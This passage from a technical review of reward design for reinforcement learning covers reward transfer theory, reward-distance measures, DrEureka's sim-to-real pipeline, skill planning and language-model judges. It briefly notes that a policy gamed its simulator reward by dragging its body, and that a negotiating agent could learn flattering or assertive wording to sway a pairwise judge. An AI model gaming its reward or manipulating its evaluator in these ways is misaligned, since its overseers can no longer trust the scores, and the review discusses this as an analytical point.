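The proof works if each action has one definite outcome, but it has a gap when outcomes are random. In an extreme case, two actions have exactly the same random effects, and any state can follow any other. All the states are linked, yet every policy is optimal under every state-only reward because the choice of action makes no difference. The expert's choices therefore reveal nothing about what the expert wants. A completely wrong reward meets all the conditions, and it will fail as soon as the two actions lead to different places.

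The converse theorem, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state, is too broad as stated. A true reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ depends on the next state, yet it keeps the best policy under any dynamics. It also meets the theorem's condition, since shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The published proof is the two-action example, which rules out rewards that credit an action with its outcome under the old dynamics, but not rewards that depend on the actual next state. The theorem also assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on actions. If the task includes saving energy, a penalty for effort belongs in the reward.

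Later researchers have tried to replace the linking condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the best policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This means that, wherever the agent starts, it eventually settles into the same group of states. Their example of the difference has three states. The agent can never leave two of them, and the remaining one leads to all three with equal probability. The states are all linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

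Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition almost always holds when the number of states is very large. Their argument treats the transition probabilities as random draws, which is unrealistic for a robot arm. More seriously, the condition also holds when two actions are identical, so it can't be sufficient for transfer. A useful condition has to involve differences in what the actions do. This fits the result that Villin and colleagues build on, that demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics make transfer possible.

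Zhang, Liu and colleagues also show that the learned reward contains a trace of the old policy when AIRL uses soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic for training the new policy.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

Designers leave things out of a reward because they write it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for the environments the designer considered.

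Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer has seen only dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. If $\tilde{w}$ are the weights the designer wrote and $w$ the weights the designer may have meant, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward in the training environment, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The formula means that designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour they like in training.

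The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and the intended weight for lava drops out of the formula. A written weight of zero is therefore equally compatible with "lava is fine" and "never touch lava", and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before it received the reward.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples many possible sets of weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, because planning for the average would ignore the uncertainty. In small grid worlds, robots using this method avoided the lava far more often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector, but all the methods did much worse when the reward was based on a classifier that could identify only the three familiar terrains.

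A robot that plans this way avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it will be essential for the robot to ask its designer. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve planning problems during inference, which takes a lot of computation.

A search like EUREKA selects a reward by the behaviour it produces in one environment, much as inverse reward design assumes designers do. If no cup stood on the table during the search, the lack of a cup term in the selected code is no evidence that knocking over cups is acceptable. This is an inference from the theory, since the inverse reward design experiments used simple rewards and no language model.

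### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Watching a policy trained on a reward can't reveal all of the reward's mistakes. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

Their measure, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly:

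1. Choose a broad sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and a next state.
2. Adjust both rewards so that any potential-based shaping cancels out.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards over the sample. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

The adjustment in step 2 is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

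where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. If $R$ contains a potential, $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s')$ appear in the averages with the opposite sign and cancel.

Two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0 have the same best policies under any dynamics, provided the sample used to compute the distance covers every possible transition. In one three-by-three grid, two rewards had the same best policy when every move worked. When the agent sometimes slipped, one of the rewards favoured a longer route away from a cliff. Training only in the grid without slipping would have made the two rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance was 0.27.

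Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return the agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in an unseen environment. The limit is proportional to

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma} \times \text{distance}$$

where $K$ is large if the sample neglects transitions that the best policies make. At a discount factor of 0.99, $16/(1-\gamma)$ is already 1,600, so the guarantee says little unless the distance is tiny.

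In practice, policies in the maze did better when they were trained on rewards closer to the true reward. One reward learned from direct labels and another learned from preferences were both within 0.07 of the true reward, and policies trained on them did well in both the original and the changed maze. The two AIRL rewards were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and new policies trained on them did badly in both mazes.

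The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage", where the reward was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two was only 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour, which rarely reached the mirage, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

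Because EPIC draws states independently, many of the transitions it uses are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural-network reward has not been trained on such jumps, so its output for them may be meaningless. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment, so the transitions are possible or nearly so.

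On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, policies scored 82.3 when trained on a reward learned from direct labels and 32.8 when trained on one learned from preferences. Yet the EPIC distance to the true reward, computed on transitions from random behaviour, was slightly smaller for the preference-based reward (0.165) than for the label-based one (0.182). The DARD distance matched the order of the policy scores, at 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one.

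| | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Next states used in the adjustment | Any state in the sample | States that a model of the dynamics predicts |
| Assumption about dynamics | None; they may change completely | Known, and nearly the same after the change |
| Main weakness | Meaningless outputs on impossible transitions | Sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have almost equal rewards |

DARD's weakness affects many robot rewards. When time steps are short and the reward is a smooth function of distance, one step hardly changes the reward, so small errors can dominate the comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions, which is another practical difficulty.

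Both measures also need a second reward to compare with. Benchmarks have a true reward, but someone with a new task usually doesn't. They could still compare several candidate rewards with each other. If rewards that score equally well in training are far apart by EPIC, agents trained on some of them will probably behave differently once the environment changes.

### How far the theory applies to reward code

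The shaping theorem applies to any reward, whether a network learned it or a language model wrote it as code. To use it, a designer would keep the task reward separate and turn each hint into a potential. The code must then use the actual next state, the learner's discount factor and a potential of zero at the end of each episode. Modern training software can still interfere with the theorem's guarantees. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines how well they hold with features such as reward normalisation and the reuse of old experience.

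The theorems about disentangled rewards apply only to rewards inferred from demonstrations, and they rely mainly on the assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. Reward code that ignores actions can still fail, because it may not be the true reward. All three terms of the box-pushing reward depend only on positions, but it isn't the true reward, and at a discount factor of 0.8 the best policy under it still leaves the box at the wall.

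The theorems assume that the reward depends only on the current step, so they don't cover some reward code. A bonus that the agent can collect only once depends on what happened earlier, as do the visit counts in ProgressCounts. Adding a "bonus already collected" flag to the state would fix this for the one-time bonus. All of these results also assume that the states and actions stay the same, so they don't apply to a robot with a different body.

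EPIC may work better on rewards written as code than on rewards learned by neural networks, because a distance formula gives a sensible number even for a transition that could never happen. This is a conjecture, since the experiments with learned rewards used networks.

A simpler test is to construct a few states by hand in the changed environment and run the reward code on them. For the table with the wall, the box could be pressed against the wall, 20 cm from the mark, in one state and halfway around the wall, 50 cm from the mark, in another. The progress term gives −0.2 for the first state and −0.5 for the second, so the reward is higher for the box that is blocked. A designer can see from this, before any training, that the straight-line distance must be replaced.

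## Moving to a new task, a new robot or the physical world

When a reward no longer fits its setting, the designer must decide how much of it to keep. The table lists the main choices, using the box-pushing reward as an example.

| Choice | Example of a change | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward and train a new policy | The box gets slightly heavier | The same variables, and terms that still rank outcomes correctly | Mixed results for rewards learned from demonstrations; very little for generated code |
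| Keep the terms and retune the weights | The mark is 30 m away | Numerical requirements to tune towards, and several training runs | GPT-4o recovered from an energy weight that was 500 times too large |
| Have a language model revise the reward | Someone puts a wall in the way | The old code, a task metric and a search | EUREKA improved human-written rewards on several two-handed tasks |
| Generate a new reward | A four-legged robot has to push the box | Code or a description of the new environment, a metric and a full search | Results on many robots and in several simulators |

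The evidence that language models can retune and revise reward functions comes from experiments that kept the robot and environment the same. A model that can fix a bad reward weight in one setting can probably also do so when the robot or environment changes, but those experiments did not test this.

A few hand-built states, like those for the table with the wall, can help a designer choose whether to reuse the old reward, retune its weights or change one of its terms. If the old reward ranks the states correctly, one training run is worth doing to check whether a policy can still learn from it. If changing a weight corrects the ranking, retuning may be enough. If no weight corrects it, as with the wall, the term has to change.

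Some search systems already separate these jobs. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes R*, which evolves the structure of a reward and then fits its parameters using preferences between rollouts. It also describes LaRes, which reduces training by recomputing the rewards of old experience whenever the reward function changes. This works because the dynamics stay the same across candidate rewards. A new robot has different dynamics, so experience from the old one would be a poor guide to what it can do.

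Another option is to skip reward design. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model rewrote a robot's controller code between attempts, and the method reached success rates of 100%, 100% and 91% on three simulated tasks.

### DrEureka's route from simulator to robot

For a physical robot, researchers usually train in simulation and move the policy, partly because an untrained policy could damage the machine.

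Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 prepare two parts of this process: the reward, and the domain randomisation that varies the simulator's physics during training. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes rewards in a EUREKA search, but the prompt includes a *safety instruction*. For the Go1, a small four-legged robot, the task was to run at 2 m/s. The safety instruction asked for a level torso about 0.34 m above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.
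2. The system takes the best policy from the search and tests it under different physics. It changes one parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still passes a success test. Ma and colleagues call the resulting ranges a *reward-aware physics prior*.
3. GPT-4 receives these ranges and decides which parameters to randomise and how widely. It does this 16 times independently.
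4. PPO trains new policies with each of the 16 configurations, always on the same reward. The researchers then test them on the physical robot.

One of GPT-4's configurations for the Go1 included these choices:

| Parameter | Values tested | Range in which the policy passed | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
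| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The ranges depend on the reward because a different reward would produce a different initial policy, which might work under different physics. The test changes only one parameter at a time, so it can miss bad combinations, such as slippery ground together with weak motors.

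### Why a reward that worked in simulation was not enough

Ma and colleagues compared the rewards with and without the safety instruction, using no randomisation for either.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (the original EUREKA) | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The policy that was faster in simulation had learned to run with the robot's hip and three of its feet dragging on the ground. On the physical track, the robot fell face-first at the starting line. A search that scores rewards only by performance in simulation does little to preserve safety terms, because a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally.

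Without the safety instruction, GPT-4's reward added up a speed term and penalties for jerky actions and rotation. It had no term for height or tilt. With the instruction, GPT-4 multiplied five terms:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert g-g^*\rVert}\; L\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. The distance between $g$ and $g^*$ measures tilt, $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, and the last term rewards small changes between consecutive actions. Because the reward is the product of these terms, speed cannot make up for bad posture. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low gets at most 37% of the full reward.

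This reward is also domain-specific. On a larger robot whose torso is normally 0.5 m high, standing at that height would cut the reward by more than half, so the policy would learn to crouch. Changing one number would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

The next comparison shows how much the randomisation matters. The track was 5 m long, and every row except the first uses the reward with the safety instruction.

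| Randomisation | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed, with the human-designed reward | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| The full ranges in which the policy passed | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's choices without any ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's choices within those ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
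| GPT-4's choices within those ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Policies trained with the same reward reached average speeds between 0.09 and 1.66 m/s, depending only on the simulated physics they were trained in. When GPT-4 had to choose the physics settings without tested ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. Many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. GPT-4's knowledge of physics was useful only after tests in the simulator had established sensible ranges.

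The table also suggests that most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design came from its randomisation rather than its reward. With the same human-designed randomisation, policies trained on the generated reward reached 1.35 m/s and those trained on the human reward reached 1.32 m/s. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.44 m/s for the human design. That design had also trained its policy for a range of speeds, not only the 2 m/s used in the test.

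The average performance of the 16 policies is a better guide to what a user should expect than the performance of the best one, because Ma and colleagues found the best by trying all 16 on the robot and acknowledge having no method for picking it in simulation. Someone using DrEureka on an expensive or dangerous machine would have to run up to 16 untested policies or accept an average one. The researchers also tested the best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet, and it matched or beat the human design.

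### A robot hand and a yoga ball

The same method trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn a cube without seeing it. In 20 seconds, DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, but they dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. A user who could not test every policy would therefore get more rotation than with the human-designed policy, but also more drops.

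Ma and colleagues also had the Go1 balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward or randomisation. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, so they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was hollow and bouncy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average, with a person holding a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. It lasted 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the physics varied more. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for over four minutes, including when someone kicked the ball.

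This is good evidence for generating a new reward when the task changes. Ma and colleagues describe the process as needing no human intervention, but their prompts contain a fair amount of expertise. A person supplied the torso height of 0.34 m. For the cube, they set a target of 0.25 radians per second because the simulator measured fast rotation badly. For the ball, they told GPT-4 to multiply any torque penalty by about 0.00001. Someone would need to recheck each of these choices for a different robot.

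### ROOT's trot on a physical Go2

A newer example is ROOT, the system that searches a tree of past experiments and uses video feedback. Sadikoglu and colleagues trained a trotting policy in simulation and ran it on a physical Go2 without further training. They transferred the policy without reusing the reward.

As with DrEureka, the preparation involved much more than designing the reward. The training simulation varied friction between 0.3 and 1.2, changed the body's mass by −1 to +3 kg, and included motor limits and delayed actions. The policy received only what the robot's own sensors could measure, such as joint angles and body rotation.

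Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT's policy with the manufacturer's controller, which plans movements using a model of the robot, and with a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward. They tested each controller in seven or eight trials. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. The manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the diagonal legs simultaneously.

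The test indicates that the coordination ROOT found in simulation also worked on a real robot, but it covered only one gait in a straight line at no more than 0.6 m/s. It did not include policies from EUREKA or the other reward-writing systems, so it does not show that ROOT's rewards produce policies that transfer better than theirs.

### Skills with preconditions and effects

Another approach is to divide a task into parts and reuse those that still work. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, did this in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, crafts tools and looks for a diamond. GPT-5 reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with:

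- preconditions, such as having wood, stone and a crafting table nearby before making a stone pickaxe
- effects, including what the skill produces and what it uses up
- code that tests for success and computes a reward

A planner then chains the skills so that the effects of earlier ones meet the preconditions of later ones, and PPO trains a policy for each skill. Once a skill starts to succeed, GPT-5 checks its description against ten successful runs and corrects the description. GPT-5 needs the whole runs because a policy may pick up a missing piece of iron along the way, which would make the original description look right.

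SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 46.9% for the best ordinary learning method. Part of the gap comes from SCALAR's narrower goal, since the other methods received equal rewards for all the game's achievements, many of which have nothing to do with diamonds. This focus also hurt SCALAR in the full version of Craftax, where it entered the dungeon in only 58.4% of episodes, compared with 96.5% for the best other method. SCALAR had skipped fights that were not strictly necessary, so it missed the practice they would have given.

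The most relevant experiment changed the crafting recipes. The table gives the success rate for collecting a diamond.

| Change to the game | PPO | SCALAR, old description | SCALAR, corrected description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
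| Iron sword needs 3 iron (irrelevant to the diamond) | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

The crafting table comes early in the chain, so a plan that calls for too little wood to build it blocks almost every later step. Correcting the description restored nearly all the lost performance. The reward code may not have needed to change, since a reward for gaining a pickaxe is still correct when the pickaxe requires more iron. Keeping the reward separate from the list of materials makes this kind of repair easy.

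These changes were convenient for the system, however, because each altered one quantity that it already tracked, in a game whose rules resemble others that GPT-5 knows. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that the skills depend on a predefined vocabulary of facts about the game. If a new rule involved something outside that vocabulary, a person would have to extend it.

### Task stages in a reward machine

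A *reward machine* represents the stages of a task as a small diagram of states and transitions. To unlock a door, the agent might begin in a "find the key" state. When a short program called a labelling function detects that the agent has picked up the key, the machine gives a reward and moves to the "open the door" state. Because the machine tracks the stage, it can reward picking up the key only once, which prevents reward flooding.

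People used to design these machines by hand. In *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), language models, mainly GPT-4o, wrote the machine, the labelling functions and a sentence describing each stage. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's sentence along with its observations. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so what the policy learns about one can help with the other.

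A single policy learning up to ten tasks at once kept a high success rate only when it had both the stage rewards and the stage descriptions. Castanver and colleagues then trained a policy on two tasks, and it solved a third task made up of similar stages without further training.

In that test, a language model wrote a new reward machine for the third task, and Castanver and colleagues reused the old policy without further training. The new machine's rewards were therefore not needed. The machine only tracked the stage of the task and signalled to the policy what to do next. Castanver and colleagues limit their claim to new combinations within one domain and illustrate it with a single example. The method would not help a four-legged robot use what a robot arm had learned.

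### Few tests of an unchanged reward

None of the studies of reward code described so far reports reusing a generated reward unchanged to train a different robot or to train in a different simulator. EUREKA's pen-spinning experiment reused a reward with new targets, but kept the same robot and simulator.

DrEureka comes closest to a test of changed dynamics, although Ma and colleagues did not present it as one. They used GPT-4 to search for a reward under the simulator's default physics, then trained new policies with that reward, unchanged, under 16 randomisations. The reward worked well in most of them. This is reward transfer in the strict sense, but only within one task, one robot and one simulator.

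Differences in code format can also make a reward harder to transfer. ROOT used two simulators for the same Go2 robot. In one, a reward is a Python function that reads numbered observations. In the other, it is a list of six to twelve weighted components that use a different set of variables, so a reward written for one simulator must be translated before it can be used in the other.

A direct test would not be especially demanding. Researchers could take a finished reward, translate only the variable names and units, and train several policies on it in a second simulator or with a second robot. They could compare the results with those of a newly generated reward. If the old reward did nearly as well, users could often skip the dozens of training runs that a new search requires.

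*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, lists transferable reward knowledge as a direction for future research. Sadikoglu and colleagues also leave reusing ROOT's lessons across tasks and robots to future work. The review suggests writing rewards in terms of relations between kinds of things instead of the variable names of one environment. A box-pushing reward could then refer to "the part that pushes" and "the object", which would suit both an arm and a four-legged robot. A person or a model would still have to match these terms to the new robot and check the weights.

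## Training from a written requirement judged by a language model

A reward written in terms of "the part that pushes" would still be code. The alternative is to keep the requirement in words and train the policy directly on a judge's scores or comparisons. RDA and ROOT instead use such scores or comparisons to revise reward code. If the judge reads text rather than images, a program must first turn each rollout into a short description.

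### Yes-or-no rewards from GPT-3

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested an early form of this approach with GPT-3. In each prompt, they described the task, the user's objective and what the agent had done, then asked whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program turned "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The agent had to decide whether to reject offers on behalf of users with different ideas of fairness, such as one who refuses any share below 30%. In two-player games like the prisoner's dilemma, the objective was a well-known concept, such as maximizing total welfare, and GPT-3 received no examples. In the third task, the agent bargained over books, hats and balls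 in a particular style, such as stubborn or versatile. Three sample negotiations defined the style, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

| Task | Correct labels, GPT-3 | Correct labels, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 reward | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 84% |

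The baseline was a small model trained on the same examples, except in the two-player games, where it was GPT-3 without the objective. In those games the agents did better than GPT-3's labels because an agent needed to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong one.

Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, including ones of their own such as "polite" or "ambitious", and to label three negotiations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agents 3.7 for matching their style, and agents trained on the opposite labels 1.6. A reward formula for "polite" would be hard to write, so this is a good use of the method, but telling a style from its opposite is an easy test.

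In the Ultimatum Game, the language model could label accurately from a single example with an explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues had to write a separate program for each task to turn the agent's behaviour into text.

### From scores to comparisons

A yes-or-no reward is sparse, but a comparison can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt even when both fail.

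Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used comparisons to train an agent for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. The game displays short messages about events, and Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model $r$, a small network, to reproduce the choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

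This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Once trained, the small network supplies the reward without further calls to the language model. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

Klissarov and colleagues still designed part of the reward by hand. They set low rewards to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in an episode, which stops the agent from repeatedly seeking out the same event. They did not have to write descriptions, because NetHack's developers had already written the messages.

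### How comparisons become advantages

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026; a different Yu from the author of *Language to Rewards*) removes the reward model as well. The method needs an *advantage* for each action, a number measuring how much better the action turned out than the alternatives. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

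Eight rollouts start from the same state and then go their own ways. At chosen moments, the judge compares every pair of rollouts still running, looking only at what happens from that moment on. The label $c_t^{ij}$ is 1 if rollout $i$ does better than rollout $j$ after time $t$, −1 if it does worse and 0 for a tie. With $n$ rollouts still running, the advantage of the action that rollout $i$ takes at time $t$ is its average result:

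$$\hat{A}_t^i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_t^{ij}$$

Suppose four rollouts attempt to push the box to the mark without knocking over the cup:

| Rollout | Results from the start | Advantage | Results from step 20 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers the box cleanly | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| B knocks over the cup at step 10, then delivers the box | −1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
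| C leaves the box halfway | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 |
| D leaves the box halfway | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 |

B's early actions get less credit than A's because they led to the fallen cup. From step 20 on, the cup no longer affects the comparison, so A and B tie and their later actions get equal credit. Nobody had to decide how many points a cup is worth, although the judge made a trade-off when it ranked B above C.

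Comparisons show which outcome is better but not by how much. An action that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time averages −1.1 points, which is worse than a safe action worth 0. But it wins 90% of comparisons with the safe action, so training favours it. This would be a serious flaw when training a car to drive, because the car must hardly ever crash. A common method that uses numerical rewards but rescales them within each group had the same flaw in Yu's tests.

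Rollouts at the same time step can also be in very different states, so an action may win only because its rollout was already ahead. Yu corrects for this with a *critic*, a network trained on the same comparisons to predict each result from the two states alone. Subtracting its prediction from the actual result leaves the part due to the action.

To test the algorithm without a judge's mistakes, Yu computed perfect comparisons from the environment's own reward. On LunarLander, the simulated landing task, the policy scored 262, against 235 for PPO with the ordinary reward. On HalfCheetah, it scored 1,481 without the critic and 2,196 with it, against 4,488 for PPO. Using a reward model trained on the same comparisons gave a score of 205 on LunarLander and 2,371 on HalfCheetah, the latter about the same as with the critic. Comparisons can therefore be enough to train a good policy, but on some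 tasks the policy performs much worse than one trained on the ordinary reward.

Pairwise comparisons need not require many labels or judge calls. Comparing all pairs only at every tenth step used about a tenth of the labels and, without the critic, preserved performance on both tasks. A judge that ranks eight rollouts compares all 28 pairs in one call.

### Scoring against comparing

To test which kind of verdict is more reliable, Yu gave two language models 2,046 descriptions of LunarLander rollouts from five stages of training. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions, and compared some descriptions in pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that each method put in the same order as the environment's reward. Ties count as half, and guessing would score 50%.

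| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Ranking was more accurate than scoring, by 7.2 percentage points for Flash-Lite and 10.5 points for Flash, the stronger model. When two rollouts were almost equally good, every method was close to chance. When they clearly differed, comparisons were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scores.

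Flash bunched its scores at the extremes, giving 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. Half of the pairs therefore tied on score, while only 2.7% tied in its rankings. A finer scale would break some ties but would probably not make the scores as accurate as the rankings. By a rough calculation, Flash's scores put only about 61% of the untied pairs in the right order, compared with 66% for its rankings.

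Comparing two answers can be less reliable than scoring each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had language models judge written answers, then made the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. A policy that moves a lander has less opportunity to exploit this weakness, because the judge reads a description generated from a fixed template. An agent that writes its own messages, such as a negotiator, could learn to sound convincing.

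Near-ties are also a problem for judges of text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair, and the models' own scores for the two answers hardly differed. One of the models also favoured whichever answer came first. Presenting each pair in both orders is an easy way to detect this bias.

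### A condition missing from the stated goal

Part of the disagreement behind the 66% accuracy came from the reward. When one lander crashed and the other did not, the rankings were essentially always right. The judges agreed with the reward on only 62% to 66% of pairs in which one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time.

In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs. Its engines were still firing slightly, so the simulator did not count it as at rest and withheld the landing bonus, which is 100 points according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation. The judge's instructions specified a gentle, upright landing on the pad with little fuel and described coming to rest as the ideal outcome, but omitted that a landing counts only once the engines are off.

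Yu considers the judge's preference reasonable under the stated goal, and anyone who only wants the lander standing on the pad would agree. An engineer who needs the engines off would disagree, and should add that requirement to the instructions. There is another mismatch in the documentation, where a lander can earn the bonus by coming to rest outside the pad, which would not meet the written goal.

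### LunarLeft

Yu then trained policies on a judge's verdicts. The task, LunarLeft, is a version of LunarLander that also requires the lander to finish on the left half of the pad. The original reward does not include this requirement. A "true objective" adds it by subtracting 80 points whenever an episode ends on the right without a crash, and Yu used it to compute perfect comparisons.

The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read the goal and the new requirement in plain language and ranked the running rollouts every 20 steps. Each training run lasted a million steps and cost about $5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

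| Training signal | Seeds | Landed | Crashed | Non-crash endings on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, PPO | 10 | 81% ± 8 | 5% ± 2 | 52% ± 13 |
| True objective, PPO | 10 | 71% ± 16 | 5% ± 2 | 67% ± 9 |
| Perfect comparisons, every step | 10 | 96% ± 3 | 2% ± 2 | 74% ± 15 |
| Perfect comparisons, every 20 steps | 10 | 92% ± 6 | 2% ± 1 | 80% ± 20 |
| Judge, first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | none |
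| Judge, improved descriptions | 5 | 27% ± 32 | 30% ± 7 | 99% ± 2 |

The hand-written reward did not include a requirement to end on the left, and 52% of the endings without a crash were there, about what chance would give. When the judge applied that requirement, written as one sentence, and used improved descriptions, the share was 99%, and at least 97% in every seed.

However, only 27% of episodes from the policy trained with the judge ended in a landing, compared with 92% for perfect comparisons at the same interval. The 99% also includes episodes that ran out of time, which were 43% of the total. If landings were on the left as often as other non-crash endings, about 27% of the judge-trained policy's episodes ended in a landing on the left. The same estimate for the hand-written reward is 42%, so the policy trained without the requirement probably satisfied the whole request more often.

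Some of the timeouts may have been landers standing on the pad with their engines running, as in the labelling experiment. If so, the landing rate understates how well the policy followed its instructions, because the judge had little basis for scoring those landers lower. Yu does not report how many such cases there were.

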